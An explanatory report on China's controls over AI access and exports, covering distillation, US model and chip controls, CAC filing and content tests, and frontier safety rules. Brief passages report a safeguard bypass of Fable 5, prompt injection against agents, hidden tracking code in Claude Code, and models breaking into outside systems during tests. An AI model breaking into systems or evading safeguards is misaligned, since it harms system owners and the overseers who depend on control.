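# China's controls on access to frontier AI and the global distribution of AI capability

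## Frontier AI, how it crosses borders and who regulates it in China

China controls the movement of artificial intelligence (AI) across its borders in both directions. Its government decides which AI services the Chinese public may use, which AI companies foreigners may buy, which AI technologies may leave the country and which foreign chips may come in. In 2001 it issued its first list of technologies whose export was prohibited or restricted. In 2021 and 2022, according to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), China became the first country to put into force detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022 and, for eighteen days in June 2026, barred foreigners from accessing two American AI models. People disagree about whether the Chinese controls change who has advanced AI, partly because they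 mean different things by "having" AI.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which are stored in a file, plus a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input such as a question into an output. The developer finds the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text, code and images and adjust the numbers to improve the outputs. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes weights as the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy of a model.

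A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, a position it usually keeps for months at most. Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell only its use. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is one of these closed models. Customers use it through Anthropic's own products or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive answers. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though they may keep the training data and methods private.

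Training and running a model both require compute, the computing power supplied by large numbers of accelerators. These are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend series. Training uses a great deal of compute over weeks or months. Running a model uses less at any one moment, but the need grows with every user and lasts as long as people use the model. A firm that has downloaded a model but has only a few chips can therefore serve only a few people.

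### Six routes across a border

AI capability moves between countries through API access, downloaded weights, know-how and source code, people, company sales, and chips. If a government regrets allowing a transfer, its options depend heavily on the route.

A provider can stop API access almost at once by refusing further requests, because the weights never leave its computers. But users keep the answers they have already received. Just Security points out that a user in a restricted country could try to obtain code for a missile guidance system from an American model without access to its weights. Answers in bulk can transfer more general capability, because a rival can send a model a massive number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an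 "industrial" scale. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). Closing an account stops further distillation, but a model the rival has already trained keeps working.

Nobody can recall published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that copies spread within hours to computers in many countries, and that enforcement then becomes impractical. A government can still control the next version, which is somewhat useful because developers replace their models often and a published model falls behind.

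Know-how, such as how to prepare training data or keep thousands of chips working together, crosses borders, as does source code. A state can require a licence for the transfer and punish an exporter who lacks one, but a recipient who has learned a method keeps it. People also carry this knowledge with them. A government can stop an engineer from leaving, or stop a company from sharing technology with its foreign staff. The American "deemed export" rule does the latter by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

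When a foreign buyer takes over an AI company, the company's staff, code, model weights and customers can all transfer at once. Authorities can block the deal beforehand or order the parties to undo it afterwards. Undoing it returns the shares and the money, but the buyer's engineers still know what they have read.

Chips are physical objects, so customs officers can stop new shipments. The seller's government can also forbid repairs. Before issuing their general rules in October 2022, American officials had already restricted the sale of certain advanced chips to China, as well as their servicing. But accelerators already in a data centre keep running until they fail or cost more to run than they are worth.

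### Three meanings of distribution

Discussions of the "distribution of AI capability" conflate who builds the best model, who has the compute to run many copies, and who can use good models at all. Only a few companies compete to build the best model, and the usual way to compare them is to run their strongest models on the same tests. Compute determines how much work a country or company can get out of whatever models it has, including how many customers it can serve or how many copies it can assign to research. Users are a much larger group, which includes every firm, school and ministry that can get answers from a good model through an API or a downloaded copy.

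If a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model somewhat weaker than the best American one, the ranking of developers stays the same, but a university in Kenya gains a model that no government can switch off. With eight accelerators, the university can run it for a research group but hardly for all its students, while a cloud company with a full data centre can offer the same model to millions. Publication can therefore greatly widen access while doing little to change who can run models at scale. Chip controls limit how many copies a country can run and, because training takes chips too, may also slow its development of new models.

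### The American controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced two export-control rules meant to restrict China's ability "to both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips" (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). The rules required exporters to have a licence to sell China certain advanced computing chips, computers containing them, or goods for use in a supercomputer. They also covered some chips made outside the United States.

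The bureau also restricted support for chipmaking in China. It required licences for goods bound for factories there that made logic chips (processors) with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips beyond set thresholds. By default, it would refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to give such factories any help. The package took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. The bureau cited weapons of mass destruction, military decision-making and human rights abuses as its reasons. Chinese officials still objected strongly to the chip controls at the first intergovernmental talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts.

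On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed what Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted from Bloomberg in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other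 models stayed available.

This was formally a licence requirement for foreigners, but everyone, including Americans, lost access to both models because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems.

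A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It then gave the same task to weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported that they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, which concerns only the task in Amazon's report and not the full abilities of Mythos 5. But if it is right, the order kept from foreigners something they could get elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code under a permissive licence in the week of the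 ban, and that another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later.

It is doubtful that the department had the power to do this. In the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the order, which appeared to rest on a provision about military intelligence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The deeper problem is that answering a foreigner's question may not be an export at all. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that a Fable user never sees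 the weights or the source code. Lifting the order did not settle the question. China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 is closer to the older American practice. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

For less than three weeks, the suspension changed who could use the best model. It did not change who had built it or remove any chips from data centres. Even so, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that it had shown allies who build their operations on American frontier AI how dependent they were.

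### Who regulates what in China

China has neither a comprehensive AI law nor a single AI regulator. The national legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but did not publish a draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. Agencies regulate AI under general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and separate rules for particular uses of AI.

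The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has written most of those rules. It is an internet regulator with direct access to the Communist Party leadership, and it came to AI through its older task of controlling online content. Developers of public chatbots must complete its filing process before launch. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls. It issued the October draft catalogue jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). MOST also advises the leadership on where the science is going. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes AI in industry and sets technical standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, plans computing infrastructure and houses the security review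 of foreign investments.

| What crosses the border | Main body in China | Others with a say |
|---|---|---|
| AI services for the Chinese public, foreign ones included | CAC | MIIT, the police ministry, the market regulator |
| Weights, source code and know-how going abroad | MOFCOM and MOST | NDRC in sensitive cases |
| Sales of AI companies to foreigners | NDRC | MOFCOM |
| Foreign chips coming in | MIIT, through rules on state purchases | NDRC, the agency for state-owned companies |

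The table has no row for the movement of staff because neither the Legal 500 guide nor Sheehan's map of the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, assigns it to any one agency.

The agencies' responsibilities overlap in practice. The CAC alone issued the draft of its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, but three other bodies also signed the final text. MOST led the early push for ethics reviews of AI research, but MIIT led the final measures, which it issued with nine other agencies in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. Observers disagree on which agency coordinates. Legal 500 names the CAC, while Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names the NDRC, which the leadership apparently asked to align AI policy across ministries after ChatGPT had shown how far China was behind.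 The two accounts may be compatible, since Legal 500 is describing the supervision of AI services and Sheehan the whole of AI policy. Sheehan admits that his evidence is thin, since the government never announced the NDRC's role and he could not confirm how it works. One public sign of the role is that the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of key regulations since mid-2023.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that some of the blurring is deliberate. Xi Jinping has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders, whose agencies check one another. For a company that wants to leave China, the agencies' rank matters more than their formal division of work. MOFCOM may open a sensitive case and manage parts of it, but the higher-ranking NDRC can step in when strategic technology or capital is at stake.

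## Registration of public AI services and the exclusion of foreign models

The CAC's filing process for public chatbots is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued on 10 July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to any service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API.

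### From finished model to public launch

The developer begins by working out which procedure applies. The full one is for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures do not define the phrase, but a general chatbot that will discuss anything with millions of people is an obvious case. The developer of such a service then goes through these steps:

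1. It carries out a security assessment, in which it tests its training data, its model and its safeguards.
2. It files its algorithm through an official online system, along with a self-assessment report. This duty began with the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, as the law professor Angela Zhang explains in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.
3. It files the service itself with the CAC, applying through the CAC's local office.
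4. When the filing is complete, it can launch. It must display the model's name and filing number prominently.

Article 17 of the measures mentions only the assessment and the algorithm filing. The CAC also requires a filing for the service itself, as an additional procedure under the same measures. A developer cannot launch without this filing, although the Chinese word for it, *beian*, suggests only a notification. Angela Zhang therefore calls the system a licensing requirement, and wrote in 2024 that no other country had one for such services.

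A company that builds an app on someone else's model can use a shorter process if that model has already been filed. The company then only has to register the app with the CAC's local office. An app built on a model that its maker never filed does not qualify.

After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works. For violations that other laws do not cover, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

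### The tests

The tests come from a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, none of which is about people losing control of a model. Eight fall under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Most of the others are commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property, or violations of personal rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

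A developer has to sample every data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting from it. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that covers all the risks except inaccuracy and unhelpfulness. It then has to filter all the data it keeps. The remaining tests cover the filtered data and the model's behaviour.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
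|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
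| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last test prevents a developer from making its model safe simply by having it refuse to answer. The questions that a general model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A model that refuses all of them fails, even if its other answers are harmless.

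Suppose a developer is preparing data for a text chatbot. It samples 1,000 pages from a web forum and finds forbidden content on 62 of them, or 6.2%, so it has to drop the forum. It can keep a news site where 41 of 1,000 pages, or 4.1%, have forbidden content. After filtering, reviewers read 4,000 items from the whole collection and reject 120. The data pass because the reviewers found 97% of their sample clean and the software check found 98.5% clean.

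The model then answers 1,000 questions for human reviewers, who accept 930 of the answers, and 1,000 for the software, which accepts 915. Both results are above the required 90%. The model must also refuse at least 285 (95%) of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 (5%) of the 300 it should answer. It refuses 288 of the first set but 21 of the second, so it fails the assessment of its output, because the developer has to meet every pass mark. After the developer retrains it to be more forthcoming, it refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but also only 282 of those it should refuse, and it fails again.

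The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a model can pass even if one raw answer in ten contains forbidden content. Providers must also screen user input with keywords and classifiers, and suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The reference method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and for monthly updates to the question banks.

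It is somewhat unclear how binding these requirements are. Another English edition, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), lists the standard as recommended, not compulsory. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in its main text, but the other pass marks are in an appendix "for reference". Still, the standard exists partly to support the CAC's filing work, so a developer that ignores it takes a risk. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China follow the national standards in at least one respect, by training on users' data by default and letting users opt out.

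The standard's American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

### How many services have passed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and another 955 apps had completed the shorter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its regular notices. Over the preceding six months, the CAC completed filings at a steady pace of about two a day. 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 120 in May and June, and 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 in July and August. The CAC completed another 133 in September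 and October.

Local registrations grew much faster over the same three periods, from 68 to 133 to 224. Most newcomers now build on a model that someone has already filed. These figures count only successful applications, and the CAC's notices do not include how many applicants it turned away or how long the others waited.

### The exemption for research and private use

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model of any size and use it for its own research without assessing or filing anything under these rules. A Chinese company can also serve customers in Brazil with a model it has never filed in China. Angela Zhang calls the exemption "extremely important" and reads it as also covering AI services for businesses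 and institutions.

This matters for frontier development because much of the work happens before a public launch, or without one. Under the present rules, a developer can build its next model while the last one is still waiting for approval, and can use the new model internally to write code. If the CAC had to approve each training run, its backlog could delay the whole industry.

The exemption helps less if the developer eventually wants to offer the model to the public. The security assessment covers the training data, including records from before the developer collected the data. A laboratory that trained on whatever data it could find might have to retrain its model. The content rules can therefore influence a model from the start, even though no regulator is involved at that stage.

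The measures define a provider as someone who offers a service, including through an API, and do not mention publishing model weights. A company that only released an open-weight model could therefore fairly argue that it was not offering a service, but anyone who then ran the model as a public chatbot in China would have to complete the filing.

### Why foreign models are absent

Chinese officials began keeping American chatbots out before China had rules for them. Angela Zhang recounts that by February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through other companies' apps. Later that year they ordered Apple to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store. Article 20 of the Interim Measures then allowed the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures" against any service from abroad that breaks Chinese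 rules, which in practice means blocking it on the network.

A foreign developer that tried to comply would have to pass the content tests, open its training data and algorithms to Chinese inspectors, and follow the separate rules on foreign investment. But the leading American developers do not want Chinese customers. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, and this has helped companies such as Alibaba and Baidu build their own models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

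Anthropic went further in September 2025, extending its ban to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate, including any that are more than 50% owned by Chinese companies. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives Anthropic's reasons: Chinese law can force companies to share data and work with the intelligence services, and such companies could use Anthropic's models for military purposes or to train their own. Because Chinese regulators and foreign providers both restrict access, neither could open the market alone. If the CAC dropped its tests, Chinese users would still have no authorised access to Claude.

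A foreign company can register an AI service in China, at least if the service uses Chinese models. In July 2026, Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed a filing for Apple Intelligence, the AI system built into Apple's phones and computers (林, 2026, *苹果“Apple智能”大模型完成国内备案 接入千问和AI能力*). Apple was reportedly going to work with Alibaba and Baidu (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). By mid-October, Alibaba's models had been cleared for use in Apple Intelligence, but the service had still not launched in mainland China, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*).

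### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

People in China can still get around both sides' restrictions and reach Anthropic's products through VPNs, which hide a user's location, or through resellers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, became popular with Chinese programmers this way. In March 2026 Anthropic added hidden code to the tool to detect such users. The code checked details such as the computer's time zone and added subtle markers to the prompts it sent back, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation.

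Security researchers found the code at the end of June and published their findings. On 2 July Alibaba told staff that it would ban Claude Code in the office from 10 July. It said the tool carried "back-door risks" and had put it on a list of high-risk software, Shen reported in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The order reportedly also required staff to remove Claude models from company computers (Hsiao, 2026, *Alibaba reportedly bans Claude Code for employees*).

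The security concern had a real basis, since Anthropic confirmed that it had hidden the code to track where users were. But Alibaba had other reasons to want its staff to stop using Claude Code. It makes a competing tool, Qoder, and told them to use that instead. Anthropic had also accused Alibaba in June of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale.

The government followed on 8 July, when it called Claude Code a serious threat through a vulnerability database under MIIT. It advised users of the versions released between April and late June to uninstall the tool or upgrade to a version without the code, but did not ban it. Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026). *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies quickly took up domestic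 alternatives such as Qoder and ByteDance's Trae.

### Do the rules slow Chinese developers?

The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, which The Star reprinted in February 2026, describes China's content rules as an extra constraint on companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek as they race to match American models. Officials first drafted a requirement that all sources of training data reflect "core socialist values". According to the article, this would have cut developers off from much of the wider internet and set them back by months, but it never took effect. Developers may now use a "reasonable" mix of foreign and Chinese data, and may use a source in which up to 5% of the items are forbidden.

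Angela Zhang thinks critics have misread the Interim Measures. In her view, they give the public little protection, mostly repeat duties from older laws, and serve mainly to signal to investors, officials and courts that Beijing wants the AI industry to grow. Her best evidence is what changed between the CAC's draft of April 2023 and the final text three months later. The draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were accurate, while the final text requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. The final text also dropped the three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, and made the exemption for research and private use explicit. She infers that the agencies in favour of development had prevailed over those in favour of control, after a crackdown had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than a trillion dollars.

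Zhang's argument is persuasive about the direction of policy but less so about the burden, since a rule can be much lighter than its draft and still be onerous. She cites lawyers who found the security assessment slow and stricter than earlier ones for online services, and she concedes that "interim" measures are a weak promise for the long term. She also wrote before the current standard came out. In a more recent defence, *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argues that quick, targeted rules let China keep up with the technology. The same name appears on the standard's list of drafters, so this is probably not a neutral view.

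Apple's delay is the best documented, but it is a poor guide to what Chinese developers face, because Apple is foreign and had to find Chinese partners. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the two years that took. The approval figures suggest that the burden on Chinese developers is modest. The CAC is completing more filings than it did in the spring, and in September and October it recorded a change to only one existing filing. Developers update their models far more often than that, so they do not seem to repeat the full procedure for most updates, although the standard calls for a new in-house assessment after important ones. Even The New York Times article treats access to chips, not content rules, as the industry's main worry.

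The rules that require Alibaba and DeepSeek to test their chatbots also protect them from competing at home with ChatGPT and Claude, and they can use the revenue from Chinese customers to fund new models. However, their engineers lose authorised access to some of the best tools for building those models, such as Claude Code, which Alibaba's programmers were using until the company stopped them.

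## Safety rules for the most capable models

No rule in force appears to require a Chinese developer to test, before training or release, whether a frontier model could break into a power company's network, help someone make a pathogen, or escape its operators' control. The content tests for public chatbots do not cover these dangers. Chinese officials and their advisers have written about such dangers since at least 2024, mostly in non-binding documents.

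| Text | Date | Binding on developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force 1 January 2026 | A law, but with duties only for the state | Support for AI, risk monitoring, supervision |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | No | Weapons knowledge, loss of control, open-weight models |
| Trial ethics review measures | 3 April 2026 | Yes | Fairness, privacy, controllability and other criteria |
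| Rules on AI agents | 2026 | Unclear | Agents that act with little human intervention |
| AI law | No official draft | Not yet | Safety standards for the whole life cycle |

### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of the national legislature added an article on AI to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which underpins China's rules on network security. Under Article 20, as translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the state supports research on algorithms, promotes training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and strengthens "risk monitoring, assessment, and safety supervision". These are all tasks for the state, so a developer cannot breach the article. Legal 500 treats the article as a legal basis for later regulations.

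The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan for other network operators, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). These fines are for failing to protect a network, so regulators could use them against a developer whose poor security led to a massive data leak, but not against one that published a model that is good at hacking.

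### Framework 2.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is the most detailed Chinese document on dangerous capability, but it has no legal force. Two bodies under the CAC released it: the national computer emergency centre and TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in China's upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework. One is that extremists could use AI systems to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework proposes keeping sensitive data from those fields out of training. To prevent loss of control, it calls for humans to make the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. It also recommends ways of rolling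 a model back to an earlier version during development, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The framework is also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, according to Sheehan and Singer. The two risks it covers are that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it and that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own. Its only countermeasure is to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. The circuit breakers do not help with downloaded copies either.

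Some of this may become binding. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the framework sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, where people use it and on what scale. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for such grading. Some of the standards that followed from the framework's first version, released in September 2024, were in force a year later, but they covered the labelling of AI-generated content, an area in which the CAC was already active.

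### Ethics review before a project starts

The trial measures on ethics review, which MIIT and nine other agencies issued on 3 April 2026, do bind developers. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The person in charge of such a project has to apply for review before it begins. The Geopolitechs translation sets out who reviews what:

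| Procedure | Reviewer | Time limit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | The organisation's own ethics committee, or an outside service centre | 30 days, longer for complex cases | Usually at least every 12 months |
| Simplified, for everyday risks and minor changes | At least two committee members | Set by the committee | Set by the committee |
| Expert re-examination, for listed projects | A panel organised by a ministry or provincial authority, after the first review | Another 30 days | Usually at least every 6 months |
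| Emergency | Committee or service centre | Usually 72 hours, or 36 if a panel must follow | Strengthened |

The applicant submits the planned algorithms, data sources and testing methods, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The reviewers consider the project's social value, fairness, transparency, traceability and privacy, and whether people can control it. They can approve the project, demand changes or reject it. The applicant has three working days to appeal to the same body. The reviewers can also suspend or end a project later if its risks change.

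Three kinds of project must go before the state-organised panel: systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The list does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons. The third kind comes closest to covering loss of control, but whether a system falls under it depends on where the system will operate. Software that runs a chemical plant would presumably qualify, while a general model that writes code on its own might not.

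### The 2026 rules on AI agents

AI agents plan tasks, use tools and act with little human intervention, so their mistakes can do more direct damage than a chatbot's. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao dates China's rules on agents to July 2026 and links the rules to the rapid spread of open-source agents since late 2025. Security researchers had shown that such agents could leak company data and login details. The agents could also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text causes an agent to do something its user never authorised.

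It is unclear how much force these rules have. Legal 500 mentions them but leaves them out of its list of the main areas that administrative measures cover, which suggests they are closer to guidance. The problems Zhao describes arise mainly when people use an agent, and are separate from whether a developer should have trained or released the underlying model.

### Can the state require a test or stop a release?

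If a Chinese laboratory plans a general model that it expects to be very good at finding flaws in software, the project leader should apply to the laboratory's ethics committee, because the model could endanger public order. The laboratory sets up this committee itself but has to let it work independently. The committee has to consider whether the model stays robust in extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. It does not have to have anyone test how well the model performs real hacking tasks, how much it would help an amateur biologist, or whether it resists being shut down. The rules also set no score at which the committee must refuse the application.

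A model meant to power a mass-market chatbot can influence public opinion, so the project goes to the state-organised panel. The panel checks the first review, and the committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion. A committee would be unwise to ignore that opinion, but the measures do not give officials an explicit veto. The measures also allow a project to skip the panel if it already faces a filing or approval procedure that includes ethical requirements, and the CAC's filing for public chatbots could be such a procedure.

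That filing gives the state its clearest power to block a model, but only from public launch in mainland China. The filing requirement does not cover internal use or customers abroad, and arguably does not cover the publication of weights. The ethics committee could still suspend the project after the weights were published, but it could no longer keep them private. The draft export catalogue separately addresses exports of offensive cyber tools.

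Chinese officials sometimes act without a formal rule. They acted against ChatGPT months before the Interim Measures existed, and they could presumably tell DeepSeek to hold back a model. But a developer cannot prepare for an informal order as it can for a test with a known pass mark, and outsiders cannot tell what would trigger such an order.

### What developers publish about their tests

Many developers outside China have published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for and what it will do if it finds them. In a November 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud (*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, 2025; *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). The other five companies, all American, had one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety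 Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

Having a framework does not prove much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Some commitments are also very weak. xAI's threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. These comparisons are about a year old, and a company may run tests it does not publish.

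American developers have also disclosed break-ins by AI models. In 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, as 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) recounts.

Hacking ability can also be a selling point. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, 周 (2026) celebrates Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for scoring 84.5 on a CyberGym test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. This was the best result in the world, ahead of Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's full weights. One test cannot show that GLM-5.3 is more dangerous overall than Mythos 5, but a regulator worried about cyber risk would want to see such a score before the model's release.

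### The planned AI law

A national AI law could close the gap. In March 2026 China's justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation, and on 31 July the NDRC promised to speed up the law itself, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

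Wang also said that developers and operators should manage risks better and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网. A duty to disclose frontier risks would be new and useful. But much of the statement was meant to reassure companies. Wang promised transition periods, guidance to make compliance cheaper, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can experiment under lighter rules. Wang did not announce mandatory tests for dangerous capability.

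Two drafts by scholars go further, but neither has any legal effect. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk AI activities, according to Legal 500. A draft from the China University of Political Science and Law calls for stronger governance of advanced systems. Much of the legal debate is about other problems. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), an article from the prosecutors' newspaper, the experts mostly discuss whether training data are legal, how to label AI-generated content and who pays for the harm it does.

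### Risk policy or state control?

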